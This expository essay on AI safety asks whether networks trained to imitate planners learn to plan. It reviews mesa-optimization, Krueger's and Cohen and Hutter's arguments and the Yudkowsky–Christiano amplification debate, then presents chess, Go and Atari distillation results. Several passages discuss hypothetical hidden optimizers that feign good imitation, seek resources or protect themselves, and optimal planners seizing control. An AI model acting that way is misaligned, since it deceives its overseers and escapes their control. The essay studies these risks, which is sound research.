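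The paper's reply to the worry about mesa-optimizers follows from the same argument. Harmful answers require the same rare pattern of coordinated mistakes whether they come from an inner optimizer or from ordinary error, so the bound covers both. The reply concerns only outputs, so it allows a predictor to search internally as long as its answers stay honest. The paper leaves open the case of an optimizer in the weights that gives coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. Such an optimizer would still need the coordinated errors that the bound makes improbable, if its assumptions hold. The paper proposes testing one of these assumptions by checking, among predictors with the same loss, whether anything the training algorithm responds to, such as gradient size, predicts which of them are dangerous by some proxy measure. If it does, C may be large.

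## Arguments about whether a good imitator of a planner must itself plan

Bengio and colleagues leave open the possibility of an optimizer hidden in a predictor's weights. Some researchers think imitation is especially likely to produce one, because a network may have to plan to copy a planner well enough. Others expect training to produce many learned shortcuts, or a planner no more ambitious than the person it copies. A small road network can illustrate the disagreement.

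### A route table and a route planner

Six roads connect five junctions, and a van has to reach the depot at D from wherever it happens to be.

| Road | A–B | A–C | B–C | B–D | C–D | C–E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

A teacher works out the quickest route for every trip, and two devices train on its directions. The *route table* stores one entry per junction: from A go to B, from B to D, from C to D, from E to C. The *route planner* stores the map and compares routes each time. Both devices give the teacher's direction at every junction, so both have zero error on the training trips.

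Now a crew closes the road from B to D. The table still sends a van at A to B, where the next entry points down the closed road. Once the closure is on its map, the planner compares A–C–D at 11 minutes with A–B–C–D at 12 and turns toward C. If the depot moves to E, the planner needs only the new destination to find A–C–E, which takes 8 minutes, while the table still directs vans to D.

Engineers who train robots by imitation face the same problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot meets.

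A larger table, with an entry for every pair of start and destination (20 in all), would still work if the depot moved. With a separate set of 20 entries for each of the 64 possible combinations of open and closed roads, or 1,280 entries in total, it would also handle closures. Adapting to a change is therefore weak evidence of planning if the training data contained changes of that kind.

Other tests distinguish the devices better. If someone announces the closure of B–D while the van is still at A, the planner changes the van's first turn, but a table with an added detour rule still sends the van to B and reroutes it only there. Testers can also close two roads at once if no training trip had more than one closure at a time. They can also time the devices, since comparing routes usually takes longer on a bigger map, while looking one up takes hardly any longer.

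The most direct test is to change one quantity stored in the device. If the length of B–D in the planner's map is raised from 5 minutes to 9, the directions at A and B both switch to C, because the route through C now beats the old route by 11 minutes to 13 from A and by 8 to 9 from B. The directions at C and E stay the same. In the table, changing one entry changes only that one direction. The stored quantities in a neural network aren't labeled, so researchers have to find them before they can run this test.

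The planner's flexibility has a drawback. If the company moves its depot to E and nobody updates the planner's destination, the planner will route all deliveries around every closure to the old depot.

### The case for inheritance

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that training a model to imitate human decisions could produce a harmful planner. If the model is flexible and favours simple explanations, it should learn a good approximation of the process behind those decisions, which involves planning. The approximation will probably not be exact, so the model may contain a planner whose aims differ from anyone's. Such a planner would probably pursue instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or protecting itself, which help with almost any aim.

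In Krueger's example, a person may plan only a certain distance ahead, or want only so much of something, and the model might infer the planning without the limit. Someone saving for a house stops once they have enough money, but a planner that had learned to save without learning when to stop would keep saving. Krueger's argument applies to any process that long-range planning describes well, not just to human teachers.

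Each step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on where the model's error falls. For example, an imitator that misjudges a person's taste in music has also failed to copy the process exactly. Krueger grants that the errors may be harmless and that designers could restrict the model to kinds of functions that don't involve planning. He also notes that a person may decide using information the model never receives, so the model's solution could look very different from the person's. He says he is significantly uncertain about how much the problem matters.

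Others argue for the first of Krueger's steps by appealing to generalization. Suppose the teacher pursues a goal and the imitator has to predict what the teacher would do in a situation unlike any in the data. It is hard to see how the imitator could do this without similar computation to the teacher's, and an imitator that can't do it is much less useful. In the road network, an imitator that gives the teacher's direction after any closure, on any map, must be doing something very much like comparing routes.

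Defenders of imitation can accept this and still deny that the imitator has a goal in the worrying sense. If a person switches from one project to another and the imitator switches too, it was following the person rather than the project. When it isn't sure what the person would do, it can look for more evidence instead of continuing. This defence works for a system that keeps learning from the person, but a network trained once and then frozen would probably carry on with the old project unless it had also learned what makes the person change projects.

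*General agents contain world models* (2025) is relevant to how much an imitator must contain. It proves that any agent able to generalize to multi-step, goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and it gives algorithms for extracting that model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with hidden information and chance.

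The theorem doesn't show that such an agent plans, because a policy can contain the information a planner would need without doing any planning. The 20-entry table is an example. Its entry for going from A to B is "drive straight to B", so a road must connect them, and all six roads can be inferred in this way. The table therefore contains the layout of the network, and its entries also constrain the travel times. But using the table takes only one look-up, with no comparison of routes.

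### Compression

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why training might favour the planner anyway. Training methods tend to produce simple functions. For a complicated task, a search can be a compressed version of the policy it produces, because the network has to store only how to find good actions rather than the actions themselves. The route planner stores six travel times and one procedure, while the full table stores 1,280 entries. With thirty roads, the planner would need thirty travel times, while the table would have to cover more than a billion combinations of closures.

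They also give a toy model of when search pays. Measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training supplies P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building an algorithm that can apply x bits of its own whenever it runs costs f(x) of the training. Whatever is left goes into tuning the policy directly, and the N situations have to share it. Each situation then receives:

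(P − f(x)) / N + x

As an invented example, let P be 1,000 and suppose each bit of run-time search requires 10 bits of training, up to a limit of 100 bits of search. With 5 kinds of situation, pure tuning gives each kind 200 bits, while full search gives each 100. With 100 kinds, tuning gives each only 10 bits, while search still gives 100. Under these assumptions, search gives more once there are more than 10 kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model rests on questionable simplifications. The assumption that each kind of situation needs a completely different policy matters most, because a shortcut that works in many situations makes tuning far more efficient than the formula implies.

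Learning from humans could also introduce goal-directed optimization. People often optimize, so a system that predicts them has to reason about optimization, and it may be able to reuse that reasoning for its own choices. This applies directly to imitative designs, and to approval-directed designs whose overseer rates actions by considering their consequences.

### Why training may leave heuristics instead

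Hubinger and colleagues list several pressures against networks learning to search. For many systems, training uses vastly more computation than a single run, so it makes sense to do the optimizing during training and produce a network of finely tuned heuristics. A penalty on running time favours precomputed answers. Gradient descent also changes a network in small steps that each have to help, and a search may be of little use until much of it is in place.

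Critics of the compression argument object that it counts a program's length but not its running time. A short program that tries every possibility can take a great many steps. A network has a fixed number of layers, so any that it uses for search are unavailable for recognizing patterns. It can also use millions of parameters without a penalty for each one, so there is less pressure for it to be compact. On this view, gradient descent would produce something like the large route table, with many entries blended together.

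A literal copy of AlphaZero's search inside its policy network would have to fit some 800 evaluations into the computation of one. Any search the network did learn would therefore have to consider far fewer lines of play or judge them much more crudely.

An imitator could fall between copying the planner's full search and not searching at all. For example, learned heuristics could pick out two or three promising lines, and a small internal search could compare them. Part of the dispute is also about what counts as search. People solving hard problems usually consider a few dozen options at most and put their effort into subproblems and analogies. Some researchers call that search because it takes in an objective and returns a plan, while others reserve the word for processes that evaluate many candidates. A network could be good at this kind of general problem-solving without meeting the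 narrower definition.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that building an explicit search into a system reduces the benefit of learning another one. This seems right for AlphaZero's play as a whole but less clear for its policy network, though the point about the policy network is an inference from the training method, not their claim. If an internal look-ahead helped the network predict the search's results, it would lower the policy loss, even though the program would run the real search anyway.

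Millidge's claim that amortized systems stay close to the pattern in their data also supports this side of the debate. He argues that if dangerous behaviour is rare in the data, more computation should make the system safer by improving its fit. Commenters objected that nobody knows which architectures can contain a direct optimizer, and that language models already imitate quite goal-directed people. They also pointed out that any behaviour can be described as modelling a distribution. If a planner produced the data, a system that stays close to the pattern may itself be planning.

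### Whether an imitator would plan like a person

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*), argue that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary, including Krueger's. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training selects for good imitation.

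One objection is that no human has ever had the power to rule everyone else, so the data provide little evidence of what a person would do with it, and some people might well use it. However, an imitator no more capable than the people it copies would have trouble gaining that power.

Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument by claiming that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". If some of the recorded actions happen to look optimal, the imitator may learn the simpler idea and then pursue X with every resource it can seize.

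Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. Even very careful human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, is nothing like taking over the world to make sure the paper is good. A predictor also has to explain the whole dataset, and it would be odd if people acted like people in most contexts but like perfect optimizers in three special ones. This reply would fail if every action in the data were optimally planned, but Cohen and Hutter doubt that anyone could build such a dataset, because people generally can't recognize optimally planned actions.

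To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a planner with no limit on its horizon takes ten fewer bits to describe than one with a limit. An ideal predictor starts out favouring the unlimited planner by 1,024 to 1. Suppose also that when the two planners would act differently, the person's choice has a probability of 0.5 under the limited planner and 0.01 under the unlimited one. Each such choice shifts the odds towards the limited planner by a factor of 50, so it is ahead by about 2.4 to 1 after two of them and about 122 to 1 after three. Choices on which both planners agree don't shift the odds, however many there are.

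So the reply depends on how often the data contain situations where the limit shows. Data about ordinary human life must contain them very often, since people stop, get tired and settle for less all the time.

Unlike an ideal predictor, a neural network may learn a general idea first and the exceptions later. Partway through training, it could have learned that people plan, but not yet how modestly they do it. Cohen and Hutter address a related concern, that a system might settle on the wrong one of two similar explanations, by noting that an advanced learner will make a small correction if it improves the fit. That should be true by the end of training, at least where the data distinguish the two explanations.

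Another of the six arguments, which Cohen and Hutter trace to Yudkowsky, is that a system able to simulate human means-end reasoning must contain a reasoner that could start pursuing goals of its own. They answer that such a subroutine needs to be given a goal, a list of available actions, and an account of what the actions do. If it works out which emails would get a batch of computers manufactured, the result is a list of emails in memory, which something else still has to send. In a deployed imitator, surrounding code may well send them. The protection then is that the final output is what the person being imitated would probably have done.

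Cohen and Hutter also consider a planner with a hidden goal that imitates well during training so that it can act on the goal later, a version of Hubinger and colleagues' deceptive alignment argument adapted to imitation. They argue that the hidden planner's only useful job during training would be to let an accurate imitation through, and "a rock could do that". Gradient descent would improve prediction by repurposing the planner's parameters, so the planner could not protect itself.

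This is a good reason to doubt that training would preserve machinery that doesn't improve accuracy. It is a weaker reason to doubt that training would preserve planning that improves the predictions, and Cohen and Hutter don't deny that an imitator might contain some. They expect it to resemble human planning, which is fairly good and a bit lazy. So they disagree with Krueger mostly about what sort of planner imitation would produce.

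Their conclusion is also limited to pure imitation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen and Hutter, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, examine the common practice of training a language model by reinforcement learning while penalizing it for departing from a model that only predicts. They find that when that predictive model is Bayesian, the penalty does not reliably control a capable agent.

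### When the teacher is a search

Cohen and Hutter write about human teachers, but AlphaZero's network learns from a search. The discussion below applies their reasoning to this case, which they do not discuss, and their replies hold up differently there.

Their doubt about building an all-optimal dataset is much weaker if a program can compute optimal actions, because then nobody has to recognize them. Every direction in the road network is optimal. A computer can also search tic-tac-toe to the end from every position and record only perfect moves. No one can do this for all of chess, but Monte Carlo tree search produces a dataset much closer to all-optimal than any record of human life.

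The point about explaining the whole dataset then supports Krueger's view. The same search, with the same objective, produced every policy target, so "play the move most likely to win" is a compact description that nearly fits all of them without having to account for special contexts.

Short searches still make errors, as Braun's comparison with longer ones showed. A strong enough predictor could learn these errors and so distinguish a short search from perfect play, just as Cohen and Hutter expect an imitator of humans to do. But many of the errors depend on details such as the order in which the search tried the moves, and a network that makes only one pass can't reproduce them all. It will tend to learn the regular part of the targets, which is mostly the preference for good moves, and treat much of the rest as noise. The teacher's limits are therefore less visible in this data than in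 human data, and harder for the network to copy.

Even optimal data would not show that the student plans. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

In Cohen and Hutter's version of Krueger's argument, optimal action is dangerous because the best way to achieve almost anything involves taking control of everything. AlphaZero's search never evaluates such a plan, because its only actions are legal moves and its model of the future stops when the game ends. A network trained to imitate this search could in principle learn the goal "win by any means in the world", but that goal is more complicated than "win on the board" and predicts the search's moves no better.

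Cohen and Hutter use similar reasoning elsewhere about a subroutine that directs a predictor's attention. The subroutine's choices have only ever affected the computation it is part of. A model of its surroundings that includes only that computation is simpler than one that also includes the outside world, and works as well, so nothing favors a model in which its choices affect anything else.

A chess student is therefore safe because the game is narrow. If the teacher instead searched over emails, payments and contracts to maximize a company's revenue, its plans could include frauds that hardly any employee would attempt, and a faithful student would learn to propose them. Cohen and Hutter's basic argument doesn't show that this student is safe, because good imitation now means resembling the search. Their argument supports imitating people, and it gets weaker as the process that produces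 the training targets becomes less like ordinary human judgement.

### How exact the imitation has to be

Amplification falls between these cases, because its teacher is a person who can call a model many times. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, set out his doubts about it in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* in 2018, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky saw promise in exact imitation, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person.

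He contrasted this with training on results. Suppose engineers reward a system for writing programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can check that a program solves the cube, but they can't easily check that it does nothing else, such as making the computer's memory emit mobile phone signals. He called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Exact imitation avoids it because the copy's outputs have the same properties as the person's would.

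The safety of an inexact imitation depends on the kind of error. A copy of Christiano that differed only in being slightly less clever would be nearly as safe as he is, but a copy that was only good enough to convince a human judge could have any flaw the judge would miss. Yudkowsky also argued that imitating a person exactly is harder than outdoing them. For example, imitating the Go master Shusaku's moves well enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating him. A system capable of exact imitation would therefore already be extremely powerful, and someone would need to have made it safe by other means.

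Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is not realistic and said that his plan did not rely on it. He hoped to train imperfect imitators that make plenty of mistakes but do no "problematic optimization", and to have a stronger overseer with some access to their internals check this. He would largely accept that the plan was doomed if someone convinced him that either such oversight or training for reliability was impossible. Whether an imitator plans internally matters more for his approach than for exact imitation, because planning by a perfect copy of a good person is not a concern, while an imperfect copy that plans could be the system Krueger describes.

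Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo as a model for amplification. Yudkowsky, too, objected that amplification lacks the outside check that a game's result provides. He imagined a Go network that chooses slightly better moves if it runs for longer. In his example, engineers train a second network to predict where the first ends up after 100 rounds, then run that network further, and so on. If the original network's judgement stops improving, nothing in this process will reveal it. Christiano granted that amplification can do no better than a human who thinks for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people who think for long enough to reach good enough answers.

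Yudkowsky still worried about the teacher that the network imitates. Many well-meaning people, each handling a small piece of a problem, could together carry out a computation that none of them understands, and their good intentions would not determine the result. Christiano agreed that aligned parts can implement unaligned optimization. He thought that experiments on simple tasks could show whether hard thinking breaks down into pieces that people can follow. If it doesn't, the network may be learning to imitate a search that nobody chose.

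### Copying a player and copying its improvement

A network could reproduce everything a planner does today without reproducing how the planner improves. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that this is what normally happens. He imagines a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained on a record of another system learning an Atari game, from random play to expertise, over a million steps. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and have it continue the sequence.

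A transformer trained to imitate a system that improved by changing its own weights millions of times would have to imitate all those changes using only its temporary activations. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could search all possible algorithms for the one that generated the data and run it, but a transformer can only learn the closest approximation that its architecture can compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does over millions of steps is to run it.

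If AlphaZero were trained by self-play to 2,500 Elo, about grandmaster level, and then stopped, training another network to copy the player at that point would be ordinary distillation. Byrnes's view implies that a network trained instead on the whole history of AlphaZero's improvement would fail to continue that improvement to 3,500 Elo with its weights frozen.

Others think a language model could do more than this by writing out positions as text. A Go board has 361 points, so a model that can read 200,000 tokens (the units of text it processes) could hold about 200 positions with a value estimate for each point. It could list 14 moves and 14 replies to each, which makes 196 positions, and use them to revise its estimate for the original position. The model would then be running a tree search in its own text. To keep the gains beyond its context length, it would have to train on the revised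 estimates, which amounts to expert iteration again.

Commenters on Byrnes's essay also argued that written notes let a model's later steps build on its earlier ones. Byrnes replied that notes help only a reader who can understand them. He proposed training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it a textbook on the subject, and predicted that it could not extend the ideas. A commenter countered that a model might learn to write explanations suited to its own abilities. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment.

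If Byrnes is right, distillation copies a planner's skill at one moment, and a frozen network would not keep improving as the original system did. This would rule out one frightening trait the network might inherit, but the network might still plan with the skill it has. A design such as amplification could also still improve, because its improvement comes from the training loop that engineers run around the network.

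## What game-playing networks keep when the search is removed

Byrnes's argument is about whether a frozen copy of a planner could keep improving. A prior question is how much skill the copy has when engineers first switch off the search. Researchers can measure this directly in board games, because the same network can play with or without search, and both versions can enter the same tournament.

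### Raw networks and full programs

In 2017, Silver and colleagues ran a tournament that tested a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for about 40 days on 29 million games, with and without search. The full program, searching for five seconds per move, reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The raw network, which played its most probable move, reached 3,055. A 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. For the 2,130-point gap, the standard Elo formula predicts that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000, a rate too low to test in a match.

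The raw network was still a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144 in the same tournament, using a tree search that ran on 176 graphics processors. By the same formula, AlphaGo Zero's raw network would win more than a third of its games against AlphaGo Fan. Training had made a single pass through the network almost as strong as the older program's networks and search together. But without search, AlphaGo Zero lost most of its advantage over its predecessors.

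The effect of removing the search depends on the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that isn't given the rules of its games. It learns a model that predicts rewards, values and good moves several steps ahead, and runs its tree search inside that model. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger as its searches grew from the 0.1 seconds used in training to 10 seconds. Across 57 Atari video games, longer searches helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played the Atari games well even with a single simulation, which means following the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the raw policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search".

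They also suggest another possible reason for a small gap, which is that MuZero's learned model may be less accurate for Atari than for Go. Searching with an inaccurate model improves play less, so removing the search does little harm whether or not the policy has learned anything from it.

A second experiment, on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, varied the number of simulations per move during training and gave every trained network 50 per move at test. Networks trained with more simulations improved faster and scored higher. Even six simulations per move were enough to learn an effective policy, although that is too few to try all eight of the game's actions. The amount of search during training therefore had a lasting effect on the networks, but because they all still searched at test, we can't tell from the scores how well each would have played without search.

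### Chess without a tree search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a strong chess engine they could distil into a network. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a given move. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates.

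The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it reached only 2299. They used that figure to set the rating scale for their own engine tournament, so the network's tournament rating is also 2299. They offer three explanations for the gap of almost 600 points. People tend to resign lost positions where a program would play on, the human and computer rating pools may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

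In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks, noting that online blitz ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and that nobody has tested the networks at slow time controls. The tournament better shows what distillation preserved, because it put the network, its teacher and several other programs on one scale. The puzzles in the last column count as solved only if the player finds every move of the solution.

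| Player | How it chooses a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | One pass | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | One evaluation per legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | One pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value only | One evaluation per legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
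| Leela Chess Zero, full | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | One evaluation per legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | 50 milliseconds of search per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Without search, its policy network plays about as well as the network distilled from Stockfish and about 180 Elo points below AlphaZero running 400 simulations. But all of these networks play worse than the search they learned from or work with. The distilled network is 412 points below Stockfish, so the Elo formula predicts that it would score about 9 per cent against Stockfish.

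The distilled network also had some help from a search. Ruoss and colleagues had recorded every forced mate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, however many moves it took. In an overwhelming position, several moves could therefore share the top score, and the network might switch from one winning plan to another between moves. In one game, a much smaller version of the network chose a mate in five over a mate in three. Switching plans makes a game longer, and each extra move is another chance for a mistake that could lead to a draw or a loss. To prevent this, the program used Stockfish to help finish some games that the network had brought to a winning position by itself. If the network's five best moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played whichever of them Stockfish rated highest.

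*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, aims for playing strength rather than a faithful copy of an engine. It gives examples of its network choosing moves whose purpose becomes clear only much later. In one position, the network pushes a pawn to trap a white rook, but it doesn't choose that move if a certain white pawn is missing. In another, it finds a long king march that the grandmaster Nigel Short made famous. The rook position is more informative because it shows the network's move changing when one detail of the position changes. A few chosen positions can't establish how often the network finds such moves.

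### Scoring every legal move is a one-step search

The table's middle method, one evaluation per legal move, still searches one move ahead, though it is easy to mistake for playing without search. In the invented position from earlier, move A captures a pawn but allows a dangerous reply, B is safer and C is a third legal move. A value-only player makes each move on an internal board and uses the network to rate how good the new position is for the opponent. If the ratings are 70 per cent for A, 45 for B and 48 for C, the program plays B, because it leaves the opponent worst off.

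A program that plays using only its value network generates candidate moves, evaluates where they lead, and chooses by the evaluation. That is a one-move-deep search by the definition used for Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). In Millidge's terms, it is a small direct optimizer built around an amortized evaluation. Ruoss and colleagues similarly describe the value-only versions of AlphaZero and Leela as a search limited to one node for every legal action. This also takes longer than a single pass through the network: AlphaZero's value-only player averaged 127 milliseconds per position, against 4.5 milliseconds for its policy.

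Their own network instead takes the current position and the name of a move, and predicts the chance of winning after that move. No code makes the move on a board first. The program still scores every legal move and picks the highest-scoring one, so the optimization remains, but the network has to compute both the effect of the move and the value of the resulting position.

Either way, the code never simulates the opponent's reply. If the pawn capture gets a low score, the network itself must have detected the danger, by recognizing the pattern or by some internal look-ahead. The one-step search outside the network only compares the moves, so any assessment of what follows the first move must come from the learned value.

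Switching from the policy to the value output, which adds one step of comparing moves, gains AlphaZero 215 of the 693 rating points between the policy and the full search, or about 31 per cent. In Leela it gains 126 of 566, or 22 per cent. But on puzzles, the value-only player closes about two thirds of the gap in both programs. These shares only roughly measure what comparing moves adds, because the two outputs learn from different targets, which may explain some of the difference.

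Ruoss and colleagues also compared three training targets, using a small network and 40 million training examples for each. One version predicted the value of a position, another predicted the value of a move, and a third predicted the move Stockfish would choose, an approach known as *behavioural cloning*. The two value versions had almost equal Elo ratings, about 250 points above the cloning version. Ruoss and colleagues think much of this gap may arise because the cloning data includes only the best move in each position and no information about how bad the others are.

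Among the safety designs, a purely imitative system resembles the cloning version because it outputs what the teacher would do. Christiano's approval-directed agent estimates a rating for every available action and takes the highest-rated one, so it resembles the value version. This one-step optimization is part of the design, regardless of what happens inside the network that predicts the ratings.

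The earlier worry that a search will find its evaluator's mistakes applies even to a search one move deep. Suppose a position has 30 bad moves and one good one, and the network has an independent 1 per cent chance of rating each bad move above the good one. The chance that it rates at least one bad move above the good one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. With 300 bad moves, it is about 95 per cent. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

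### Imitating a search and playing without one

A network can copy a search's choices very accurately and still be poorly prepared to play without the search. Miłosz and colleagues studied this with a 191-million-parameter Leela network that had learned to predict the visit counts of an AlphaZero-style Monte Carlo tree search. They identify two mismatches between the network's training and its use.

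The network is trained to match the search's visit counts, which are only a noisy guide to the move that gives a player without search the best chance of winning. Suppose a sacrifice wins only if the player then finds five exact moves. The search will give the sacrifice most of the visits because it can also find those moves. A player without search may do better with a quieter move that leaves more room for error.

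The network also reaches positions that were rare in its training games, because those games come from players who search, and a player without search makes different mistakes.

To reduce both mismatches, Miłosz and colleagues let the network play against itself without a tree search and trained it for another 2,000 steps on how the games went. The signal for a move is the change in the network's own estimate of its score:

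A(s,a) = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Here v(s) is the expected score of the player to move, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, and s′ is the position after move a. If v(s) is 0.50 and the opponent's expected score after the move is 0.42, the player's expected score is now 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. The signal is 0.58 − 0.50 = +0.08, so training makes the move more likely. Training also penalizes the network for dropping moves to which the original network gave high probability.

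Moves now gain or lose probability according to where they lead, so the network is no longer imitating a search. The value estimates that provide this signal are themselves trained on later positions and final results. The lookup that a value-only player performs during a game now happens during training, and only for the move the network played.

| Network | All puzzles | Hardest puzzles | Elo relative to original |
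|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9% | 60.0% | 0 |
| After self-play, variable randomness | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 |
| After self-play, fixed randomness | 94.7% | 62.2% | +17 |
| After training on puzzles only | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 |

The two self-play versions differ in how the network samples its moves during training. The ratings have margins of error of about 8 points either way, and Miłosz and colleagues warn that the best of many configurations will look somewhat better than it is. In 1,000 direct games against the original, the version with the highest rating won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. So the mismatches were real enough for a short period of self-play to improve tactics, but playing strength rose only slightly.

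The puzzle-only network gave the more surprising result. After the same 2,000 steps of training, on solutions to other puzzles, it improved about three times as much on the test puzzles as any self-play version, yet it lost 730 of 1,000 games to the original. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the losses to the kind of positions it trained on. A puzzle always contains something to find, but most positions in a game don't, and choosing well in those had evidently depended on habits that the puzzle training damaged.

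A different self-play variant supports the same point from the opposite direction. It used a strong bonus for varying its moves, regardless of whether they were worth trying. It still solved 83.1 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, but lost 933 of 1,000 games. Its puzzle accuracy alone would have suggested that it was a competent player. For any distilled system, a high score on selected hard cases doesn't establish how well it does over a long run of ordinary ones, where each choice determines the next situation.

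### Skill at different depths

Forced mates allow a finer measurement because the number of moves to mate is exact. Miłosz and colleagues counted a position as solved only if the network kept the forced mate at every turn. The last row below is a rough estimate of first-move accuracy, calculated by dividing each of their success rates by the rate for mates one move shorter. This assumes that after a correct first move, the remaining mate is as hard as a typical one of that length.

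| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| Implied accuracy on first move | 99.9% | 98.9% | 93.7% | 83.3% | 75.2% |

The first move itself gets harder to find as the mate gets further away, so the decline is not only due to errors accumulating over a longer line. An exhaustive search deep enough to reach the mate would find all of these moves, so the network hasn't kept that ability in full. But it still finds about three quarters of the first moves in mate-in-five positions in one pass, which is a considerable skill.

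Self-play raised the success rate on mates in four from 77 to about 81 per cent. To see where gains like this come from, Miłosz and colleagues examined 231,739 positions from their puzzles. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of them, and in 71 per cent of those the right move was its second choice. The self-play networks corrected about 41 per cent of the errors where the original had given the right move a probability above 0.3, but none of the 390 where it had given less than 0.05.

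Much of what the original network had kept from the search thus did not show in its top choice, because the network ranked the right move slightly below another. Some evidence from a smaller Leela network suggests that the right move can lead in the middle layers before later layers override it. The self-play training mainly reordered moves that were already near the top, and there is no sign that it taught the network to find moves it had previously ranked low.

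The original network had also kept some of the search's breadth. Miłosz and colleagues sampled distinct sequences of four moves, two by each side, from the start of a game. They needed about 22,000 sequences to cover 95 per cent of the original network's probability. After self-play with the penalty for dropping promising moves, about 1,400 were enough. After self-play without any such penalty or bonus, a single sequence held 99.9 per cent of the probability. This network was still about as strong as the original when each played its top move, so a network can lose nearly every alternative with little change in its rating.

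### Switching a guide on and off

Comparing a program with and without its search measures the skill left in the network, but it doesn't isolate what the network learned from a particular feature of the search. To isolate that, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, added a tactical guide to an AlphaZero-style search and switched it on or off separately in training and in testing. They used nine-by-nine Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, and full-size Go.

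The guide is a set of rules for finding urgent moves, such as blocking an opponent's row in Gomoku or rescuing stones about to be captured in Go. It acts only at the root of the search, where the program compares its immediate options. The soft version raises the prior probabilities of urgent moves, while the hard version removes all other moves whenever it finds an urgent one. The network never receives the guide's output, and the loss has no term for it. Anything the network learned from the guide must have come through the visit counts it trained on and the positions from the games.

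Li and colleagues trained networks from identical starting weights with no guide, the soft guide or the hard guide. They then gave them positions that required a defence and counted how often the program chose a correct defence.

| Guide in training | Guide at test | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Soft | Off | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Hard | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| None | Hard | 100.0% | 99.4% |
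| Hard | Hard | 100.0% | 99.6% |

Training with the guide nearly doubled the rate of correct defence in Gomoku and raised it from almost nothing to about a third in Go, even though the guide was off during testing. Training with the soft guide, which only changed how the search distributed its visits, worked about as well as training with the hard one, so removing the alternatives was unnecessary.

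The near-perfect scores in the last two rows don't measure learning. When the hard guide finds an urgent move, it replaces the network's probabilities with its own scores and lets the search choose only among urgent moves, which the rules guarantee are correct defences. These near-perfect scores are useful for checking that the positions were solvable and for judging how much the networks had not learned.

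The Go results show why the guide needs to be switched on and off separately in training and at test. An ordinary comparison, between an unguided program and one that had the guide at both stages, would find a gain of about 99 points. Only 33 of those points remain when the guide is turned off at test. The other 66 come from having the guide available when the program chooses a move. A developer who looked only at the complete program could easily conclude that the network had learned three times as much as it had.

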